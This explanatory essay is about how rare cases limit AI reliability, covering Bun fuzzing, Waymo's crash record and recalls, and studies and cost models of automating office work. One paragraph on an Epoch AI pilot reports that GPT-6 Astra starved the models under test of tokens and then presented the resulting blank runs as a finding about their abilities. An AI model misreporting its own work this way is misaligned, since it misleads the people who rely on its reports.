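Bun's developers now also use fuzzing, which means testing a program on unusual inputs that are generated automatically. They have run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on such inputs 100 billion times, which has led to about 15 fixes. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes but less good at finding wrong answers, because nobody has written down the right answer for a random input. After a rewrite, though, developers can run the old and new versions on the same input and investigate any differences in their results.

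A new feature has no old version to check it against, so the developers have to decide what the software should do in each unusual situation and write the tests themselves. They may not think of a situation until a user runs into it.

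## Driverless taxis: a strong average record and repeated trouble with unusual situations

A software developer can usually fix a mishandled unusual input after a user reports it, but a driverless taxi encounters unusual situations on public streets with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways because they kept driving into roadworks.

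### The record and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's published safety data. The table compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
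| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. A count as small as three could easily have been higher or lower by chance, but the true reduction is still very likely between 85% and 99%.

Waymo builds the benchmark from public records in three steps:

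1. It takes police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and divides the number of crashed vehicles by the miles that people drove.
2. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts.
3. For the any-injury row, it adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police.

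Without the third step, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows don't include this adjustment, so they may understate Waymo's advantage.

Critics often object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has no crash benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, since nobody records how many miles they drive. The age of people's cars seems to matter less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than the recent models among them.

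Critics also point out that Waymo is assessing itself. The company publishes the underlying data, so other researchers can check the figures. Journals have also reviewed the method, though Waymo's staff led the research.

The omissions matter more for unusual situations. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. When Waymo suspends service in a storm, its cars add no crashes to the data, while the human figures still include people who drove through the storm. The comparison also counts only crashes, so a car that passes a stopped school bus or blocks a fire engine without hitting anything doesn't affect the 95% figure.

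Waymo's cars have handled many common dangers well. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the human rate, with 88 rather than 169, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Some of these dangers are rare for any one driver but common for a fleet. Waymo says its cars regularly meet pedestrians who appear suddenly from behind parked vehicles. But in January 2026 a Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

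### A power cut and 7,000 dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. Drivers rarely see a dark traffic light, but the rule is simply to treat the intersection as a four-way stop. Waymo's software follows that rule, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

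Before crossing, though, a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm its interpretation of the scene, a step Waymo had introduced as a precaution in the early days of the service. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the jams while they waited. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

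To see how such a backlog can form, suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, for unrelated reasons, and each request takes a minute to answer. That makes 100 requests an hour on average. Because the requests are unrelated, more than 130 arrive in only about two hours out of every thousand. Five people can answer 300 an hour, which looks like a generous margin.

Then a power cut makes every moving car request help twice an hour. The fleet now sends 2,000 requests an hour, and cars start to queue. The queue grows until only 150 cars are still moving, because together they send 300 requests an hour, which is as many as can be answered. The other 850 are stopped in the street, and each waits nearly three hours for an answer.

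Doubling the staff to ten would still leave 700 cars stopped. Answering everyone promptly would take 34 people, although fewer than two are busy at any moment on an ordinary day. A company that staffs for the average number of unusual cases will therefore have far too few people when one event causes thousands of them.

Real delays could be even longer. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* noted that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free the cars in the right order. Smith also speculated that poor systems for sorting requests might have made the delays compound. If the power cut had also taken down the mobile network, no help could have reached the cars.

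Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but it also means people will check fewer of the software's decisions.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas, as in other states, must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Stopped school buses are an everyday sight for people, but a taxi encounters them on only a tiny share of the miles it drives.

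In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on too soon. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the regulator NHTSA, explains why. The software has features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. After an August release changed how it predicts what other road users will do, it sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as being in the bus's way, so the car moved off. Making way is sensible when a bus is trying to leave, but wrong when it is letting children on or off. Language models make a similar mistake on the car wash question.

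Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions resulting from the fault. It had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had stopped the violations. Most of the incidents it had found happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street.

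The finding that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If the fix had changed nothing and NHTSA had counted incidents over that whole period, about six in seven would have come after the fix, so a bare majority would be compatible with a large improvement. The total isn't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March.

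*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one of the later violations, in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

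Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the human baseline was poor too. But here the software might have done better on its own than with a person checking it.

### Roadworks, closed lanes and police hand signals

Roadworks are routine for commuters as well, but Waymo's cars have probably encountered far fewer on freeways than on city streets. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the first incidents. On 11 April, one Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

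Waymo took its cars off freeways and updated the software in June. The new version was supposed to recognise roadworks better and slow down when it detected that the car might be in them. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to step in. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July.

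In November, three Waymos entered a closed stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around police who were holding back freeway traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

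Waymo emphasised that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

These incidents came in clusters of five cars in one day, then seven, then three in a single closure. Human drivers mostly misread closures for individual reasons, such as tiredness or a glance at a phone. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next will probably misread it too. Even if the fleet made fewer such mistakes per mile than people do, a road crew could face several in one night.

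Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on 19 November. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other covers intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

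The second recall shows how common events can combine into a rare case. Police officers direct traffic fairly often, and vehicles block one another's view all the time. But few recordings will show an officer disappearing from view just as a car acts on a hand signal, and there are a great many other such combinations.

### Flooded streets

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt. Better detection alone wouldn't have been enough, because the car had recognised the unusual situation but responded incorrectly.

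Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it developed a permanent fix, it kept its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

San Francisco had the opposite problem on 18 November, when water spouted from manholes and flooded two lanes of Oak Street. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still usable (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*) and agreed to pause service in San Francisco again on 23 November, ahead of the next storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

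Stopping would have saved the car in San Antonio, but the car on Oak Street caused a problem by stopping. So "if in doubt, stop" is not a safe rule for every unusual situation. Smith suggests that a car shouldn't count as fully able to drive itself if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't.

### Why rare dangers are hard to measure

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The American rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If fatal crashes happen at a rate r per mile, the probability of having none in m miles is about e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, that probability has to be at most 5%. This requires rm to be at least 3, so

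m = 3 / r = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of that. The requirement also assumes no fatal crashes. One would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Crashes with serious injuries happen at about 20 times the RAND death rate, so Waymo's record already supports some conclusions about them.

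Any single version of the software is harder to prove safe by the same calculation. The release with the school bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so that release covered roughly 18 million miles. Even if it had no crashes of a given type over that distance, Waymo could rule out only rates above one per six million miles. Waymo would go through many releases in the time it would take one to drive far enough to show a low rate of deaths. Waymo found the school bus fault because it was tracking violations, which are much more frequent than crashes.

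Safety in rare conditions is even harder to assess. Suppose one mile in 100,000 is flooded. A record of 271.3 million miles would include only about 2,700 flooded miles. Even if the cars had no crashes on those miles, their true crash rate in floods could still be as high as one every 900 miles. At that rate, flooding would cause only about three crashes over the whole record, compared with the roughly 1,000 injury crashes expected from the human benchmark, so the average could look excellent even if the cars were dangerous in floods.

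### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on computer vision for self-driving, described the work of making self-driving reliable as a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third. He thinks each nine takes about the same amount of work, and estimates that Tesla got through two or three in his roughly five years there.

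This is one engineer's impression, not a measurement, but it explains why impressive demonstrations came so many years before driverless taxis. The human benchmark is 99.9996% of miles without an injury crash, or five nines, and Waymo's figure is 99.99993%, or six. Nines on different measures aren't equivalent, though, and nobody has published the share of roadworks or flooded streets that Waymo's cars handle correctly.

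Karpathy's account, in which each further nine of reliability takes the same effort, is more optimistic than Hutter's lookup table, which can need a hundred times as much data for each further nine. Equal effort is plausible only if the developers' tools improve and the fleet grows quickly, or if what the software learns from one situation carries over to others.

### Simulated scenes and restrictions

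Developers can simulate rare situations instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. In February 2026 Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which uses Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate realistic driving scenes, including camera images and simulated laser-scanner data. Its examples include a tornado and an elephant. Unlike reweighting, simulation can supply examples that the training data lack.

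But someone still has to think of the situation and decide what the car should do in it. The generator also learned from recordings, so a flood it generates may look convincing even if the water behaves wrongly. The San Antonio flood and the May roadworks incidents came after Waymo presented the model, so such a tool doesn't prevent every failure, though it is unknown how many others it has prevented.

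Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions help because Waymo's own record has few fatal crashes. But human drivers' crashes won't include mistakes peculiar to the software, like moving off to make way for a school bus that is loading children.

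Restricting where and when the cars drive works even if the software doesn't improve. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that the state adopted in April 2026. The rules let emergency officials electronically order a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

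A forecast can warn of a storm a day ahead, but a power cut comes without warning, and an order to leave doesn't help a car that is already stuck. A fleet kept off the road during floods also collects no examples of driving in them. If many people depend on driverless taxis, suspending the service could leave them stranded in an emergency. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that account for this dependence.

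### The people who handle the hard moments

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest. People also get less practice because the machine does the routine work, so they may be at their least skilled when they have to take over. Doctors who regularly use AI may already be losing skill in this way.

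Waymo's remote staff partly avoid this problem. They deal with a whole fleet, so they probably see more odd street scenes in a week than a taxi driver sees in a year. However, they judge each scene from a distance, and most of their answers may confirm what the software already had right, which is poor preparation for when the software is wrong. The question about the school bus in Austin wasn't hard, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined why the remote agent got it wrong.

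A citywide emergency is rare even for them. Bainbridge suggested practising on simulators, but warned that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't foreseen. Waymo and San Francisco could at least rehearse another power cut, including one in which the mobile network also fails.

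## Office work: how much can be handed over, and when more accuracy stops paying

A driverless taxi has to deal with whatever is on the street, but an office can give some tasks to AI, keep the others, and read a draft before sending it. A firm therefore has to decide which tasks to hand over and how much to spend on making the AI more accurate.

### 758 consultants with GPT-4

A 2023 experiment showed that AI can help skilled office workers on one task and harm them on another. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4. About half of them planned a new shoe and its marketing, in 18 small tasks that suited the model. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster, and got quality ratings more than 40% higher. As in customer support, the weaker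 performers gained most.

The other half got a single business case, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The consultants had to choose which of a company's brands it should invest in. Interviews with company staff contained details that changed the answer the spreadsheet suggested. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose correctly, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had some training in how to use it. Graders still rated the recommendations written with GPT-4 more highly, so a manager would have had trouble spotting the wrong ones.

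Several hundred people worked on the business case, so the harm from using GPT-4 is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is a single case designed to make GPT-4 fail, so it can't show how often AI misleads consultants or its net effect on their work. Consultants compare brands all the time, so this wasn't a rare kind of case for them.

The model in that experiment is now more than three years old. Mollick (2026), who worked on the experiment, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. The gaps no longer come from simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

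### Longer tasks fail only slightly more often

To learn how often AI can do office work, researchers need to test it on thousands of tasks that weren't chosen because AI does them well or badly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. They collected examples of 6,648 tasks, had five of 41 language models attempt each example, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

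Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers reached that level. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

Those figures are surprising to anyone who has done the usual sum about the last mile, the work between a system that is usually right and one that can be relied on without a person. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

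0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

and for a task ten times as long it is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 30,000. Yet Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to a little over 53%.

The table shows their fitted curve beside the sum. The values in the last column come from treating each ten minutes of work as an independent step with the same success rate as a ten-minute task.

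| Time the task takes a person | Success on the fitted curve | Success if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 68% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 2% |
| 1,000 minutes | 55% | Practically zero |

The calculation is correct, so its assumptions must be wrong for this kind of work. One assumption is that a single mistake ruins the whole task. A program with one faulty line may not run, but a manager may accept a ten-page briefing with one weak paragraph. This could be why METR's measurements, mostly on software tasks, show success falling much more steeply as tasks get longer. Another assumption is that every task is equally hard per minute. If a model could always do 60% of tasks and never do the other 40%, its success rate would be 60% at every length. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Success ranged from 49.8% on legal tasks to 69.0% on the text-based parts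 of installation, maintenance and repair, a difference nearly three times the effect of a tenfold increase in length.

The fitted curve is probably also a little too flat. Workers estimated the lengths themselves, and random errors in their estimates would make any real relationship look weaker.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is the same progress as a gain in success rate of 8 to 10 percentage points a year, because their curve is flat. The success rate falls by only about two points when a task's length doubles.

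How steeply success falls with task length also affects how suddenly workers would notice the change. If the drop were steep, models could quickly go from nearly always failing at day-long tasks to nearly always succeeding. With a flat curve, all tasks improve together and more gradually. If the trend continued, models would succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, which Mertens and colleagues treat as an upper bound because progress may slow.

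The 60% applies to only part of office work. The researchers first used GPT-4 to screen the catalogue, and kept only tasks on which it predicted a language model would save at least 10% of the time.

The study also offers little evidence about rare cases, because a long task isn't necessarily a rare one. A quarterly sales report takes days but is routine, while a customer's question about an obscure tax treaty may take five minutes to answer. The raters judged whether each example was realistic and representative of the job, and the researchers dropped those that failed. This is sensible for measuring typical work, but it removes many of the odd cases on which models might do worst.

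### A research group tests AI on its own work

Epoch AI ran a more demanding test, using tasks from its own staff's work and the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November results, none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, scoring 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

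Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model reviewing its own draft would be a poor substitute for a human editor.

An earlier round in October shows more clearly what went wrong. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that each model got 11 tasks, about as much context as a new employee, a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported this as an important finding about the models'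 abilities. On another task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had plenty of Epoch's charts to follow as examples.

Most of these tasks are routine for Epoch's staff, so rarity isn't the obvious explanation. Models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Some of that judgement may depend on unwritten knowledge, such as the reasons for odd code in old software. But an experienced researcher at any institution would have checked why a fifth of the runs were blank.

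A model can score 82% on average and complete none of the tasks because the score measures how much of the standard its work met, while a task passes only if the work meets all of it. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently. It then meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 98% for each requirement, it would meet all ten 82% of the time. The same calculation failed to describe Mertens and colleagues' tasks, but it works better here because Epoch's graders checked each answer item by item, while Mertens and colleagues' raters judged each answer as a whole.

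Epoch also removes tasks that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. "None on any task" therefore describes only the remaining tasks, and later results will tend to look similar if Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models pass.

Tests on freelance work give a result between these two. The Remote Labor Index covers whole projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The best AI system matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that rise may come from the software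 around the model, which the testers also upgraded.

### Where a firm should stop

A draft that needs corrections can still save time. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, ask how accurate an AI system a firm should pay for, given that people can finish what it gets wrong. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A system's accuracy improves predictably with more data, more training and a larger model, but each further improvement needs much more of them than the last. Accuracy therefore gets more and more expensive.
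2. A more accurate system leaves less work for people, but the savings shrink, because each halving of the error rate removes less work than the one before.
3. The firm should buy accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves. That point often comes before the system can do the whole task, so people keep doing the rest.

An example with simple numbers shows how early that point can come. Suppose the error rate falls as the square root of spending, which is also how Hutter's lookup table improves with data when the tail is only moderately heavy. Halving the errors then costs four times as much, and cutting them from 10% to 1% costs 100 times as much. Say that a system with a 10% error rate costs $10,000 a year, and that the firm now spends $200,000 a year on staff for the task. The staff redo exactly the cases that the system gets wrong. If e is the error rate, the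 total cost is

100/e² + 200,000e

where the first term is the system and the second is the staff.

| Error rate | System | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 20% | $2,500 | $40,000 | $42,500 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 1% | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $1,002,000 |

The total is lowest at 10%. Going from 11% to 10% costs about $1,700 and saves $2,000 of labour, but going to 9% would cost about $2,300 more and save the same $2,000. A firm that insisted on 1% would pay an extra $990,000 to save $18,000, and would be far better off without AI.

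The example makes AI look better by assuming that the leftover cases take no longer than the others. If they took four times as long, like the hour-long requests in an office whose average was 15 minutes, the staff would cost $80,000 at a 10% error rate, and it would pay to reduce the error rate to about 6%.

It also assumes that the staff know which cases the system got wrong. Li and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring, in bits, how much uncertainty the AI's answer leaves for a person to resolve, and assuming that human work falls in proportion. A yes-or-no decision with even odds contains one bit of uncertainty. If an AI's answer is right 90% of the time, with no sign of when it is wrong, 0.47 bits remain, so the AI removes only about half of the work. With this measure, the firm in the example above would stop improving accuracy at an error rate of about 6.5%, and its total cost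 would be about $93,000, three times the earlier figure.

AI isn't worth using for a task if just building the system would cost more than all the labour it could save. Full automation is cheapest when the system reaches the accuracy the task needs before costs climb too steeply. Li and colleagues expect most tasks to fall between these two cases, and argue that partial automation will often be permanent rather than a stage on the way to full automation.

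They tested this on computer vision, AI that interprets images, because researchers have measured how its accuracy grows with spending. They found 420 tasks in 263 occupations that computer vision could help with, and asked workers and other experts how accurately each task must be done. If every firm built its own system, automation would be worthwhile for work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for those tasks. Most of the labour saved would come from automating only part of a task.

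The 11% applies to one kind of AI and to firms that each pay for their own development, so it is not a limit on AI in general. A firm that uses a chatbot starts from a model that someone else has already built. For tasks that the model does well enough without further training, the firm avoids most of the cost in the first step.

### When a firm can skip the check

The last gain in accuracy can be worth more than earlier gains in one case, when it brings AI up to the human standard on a task. The extra value comes from no longer having to check the work. Hong and colleagues argue that people will then hand the task over altogether, and they expect much larger economic effects as more tasks reach that standard.

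Take a task that takes 90 minutes by hand, where checking an AI's answer takes 15 minutes and a person redoes the failures from scratch. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the average time in minutes is

15 + 90(1 − p)

which is 42 minutes at a 70% success rate, 19.5 at 95% and 15.9 at 99%. Past 95% there is hardly anything left to gain from accuracy as long as someone checks every answer, because nearly all the remaining time goes on checking.

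Now suppose the firm stops checking, and each mistake takes 20 hours to fix. At 95% success, fixing mistakes takes an average of 60 minutes per task, three times as long as checking. At 99% it takes 12 minutes, and checking is no longer worthwhile. The two methods take the same time when the error rate is about 1.4%. If a mistake took 200 hours to fix, checking would remain worthwhile until the error rate fell to about one in 800.

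Whether the last percentage point of accuracy is worth pursuing depends largely on how much harm a mistake does. A bad chart does little harm if someone notices it at a glance, which may be why Epoch could hand over much of that task when the model succeeded only "most of the time". The same success rate would be far too low for a payroll run or a contract.

Dropping the check also removes the main way a firm finds out about unusual cases. A system with a 99% success rate can still fail every time on a rare kind of request. A firm could keep checking a small random sample, but it would contain few rare requests. Checking the requests that look least like past work would catch more of them.

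### Sharing a system, and customers who are all different

Firms can also afford a more accurate system by sharing its cost. In the square-root example, a firm with its own system has the lowest total cost at a 10% error rate. If 1,000 identical firms share one system, an improvement saves labour at all of them, and the error rate with the lowest total cost falls to 1%. The system then costs $1 million, or $1,000 per firm, and each firm's total bill, including labour, falls from $30,000 to $3,000.

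Li and colleagues find the same effect in their computer vision data. When one service or AI agent can serve every firm that does a given task, the share of pay worth automating rises sharply. Firms that adopt such a system usually automate most of the task and keep people for a small remainder. Sharing also helps explain why automation tends to start in large firms and with standardised tasks, since a large firm can have as much work for one system as many small firms sharing it.

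Sharing works only as far as firms have the same cases. *Taming the Tail* (Casado and Bornstein, 2020), a report for the venture capital firm a16z based on conversations with dozens of machine-learning teams, describes how rare cases raise costs when customers differ. Companies that analyse factory floors often end up with a separate model for each customer or even each assembly line. A music streaming company needed a different playlist model for each country. One customer's rare cases then provide few useful examples for the next, and the supplier has to redo much of the work with each sale.

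Casado and Bornstein also estimate that developers may at some point need ten times as much data to make a system twice as good. That is an impression from interviews, and "twice as good" is subjective. If it meant half as many errors, cutting errors from 10% to 1% would take about 2,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times under the square-root rule. They add that the economics of an AI business can get worse as it grows, because it has already served the common cases and has to spend more on each remaining case.

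The teams they spoke to had found ways to limit the problem. Some restricted what users could enter, so that fewer odd inputs reached the model. Others split a task into parts. Engineers at Cloudflare, which protects websites, couldn't build one good detector for the hundreds of kinds of automated visitor, but they built six or seven that worked well, each for a broad group. Other teams passed exceptional cases to a person, as Waymo does with its remote staff.

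The report is from August 2020 and mostly concerns systems trained for a single task on labelled examples. It mentions GPT-3, an early large language model, as a promising way to reduce the work for each customer, but found few companies making heavy use of such models. General-purpose models now do much of that work. A supplier can often give a model a new customer's documents instead of training a new model on the customer's data. Differences between customers are still expensive to handle when nobody has written them down.

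### A stopping point that moves

The case for lasting partial automation also depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

If the whole cost of accuracy fell that fast, the firm in the example would soon want a much more accurate system. Its most economical error rate would fall from 10% to 4.3% after one year, 1.8% after two and 0.8% after three. By then, a system with a 1% error rate, which wasn't worth buying at $1 million, would cost about $450. Automation would always remain partial, because the last errors always cost more to eliminate than to correct by hand. Under the square-root rule, the firm does best when it spends twice as much on staff as on the system, however cheap the system gets. But after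 three years, its staff bill would have dropped from $20,000 to about $1,500, and people would be doing less than a hundredth of the work.

That calculation probably exaggerates how fast the stopping point moves. Roodman's estimate uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which is office work. The best-known example also shows an unusually large price drop. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on a multiple-choice science exam in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. A later OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop at roughly 725-fold in under 18 months. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

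*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline, with the price of a given score falling 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A firm content with last year's accuracy can therefore get it for much less, but one that needs the best available may pay more than before. Many tasks don't justify paying for the best, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (November 2026) that this was already true of Claude Fable 5.2.

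These prices are also only for running a model. Much of the cost of handling a firm's rare cases comes from finding past examples, working out what the right answer was and checking what the model does with them. An accounts department may have had the same unusual dispute with a supplier three times in ten years and settled it by phone each time. The person who remembers those calls may have retired, and a cheaper model doesn't make them easier to reconstruct.
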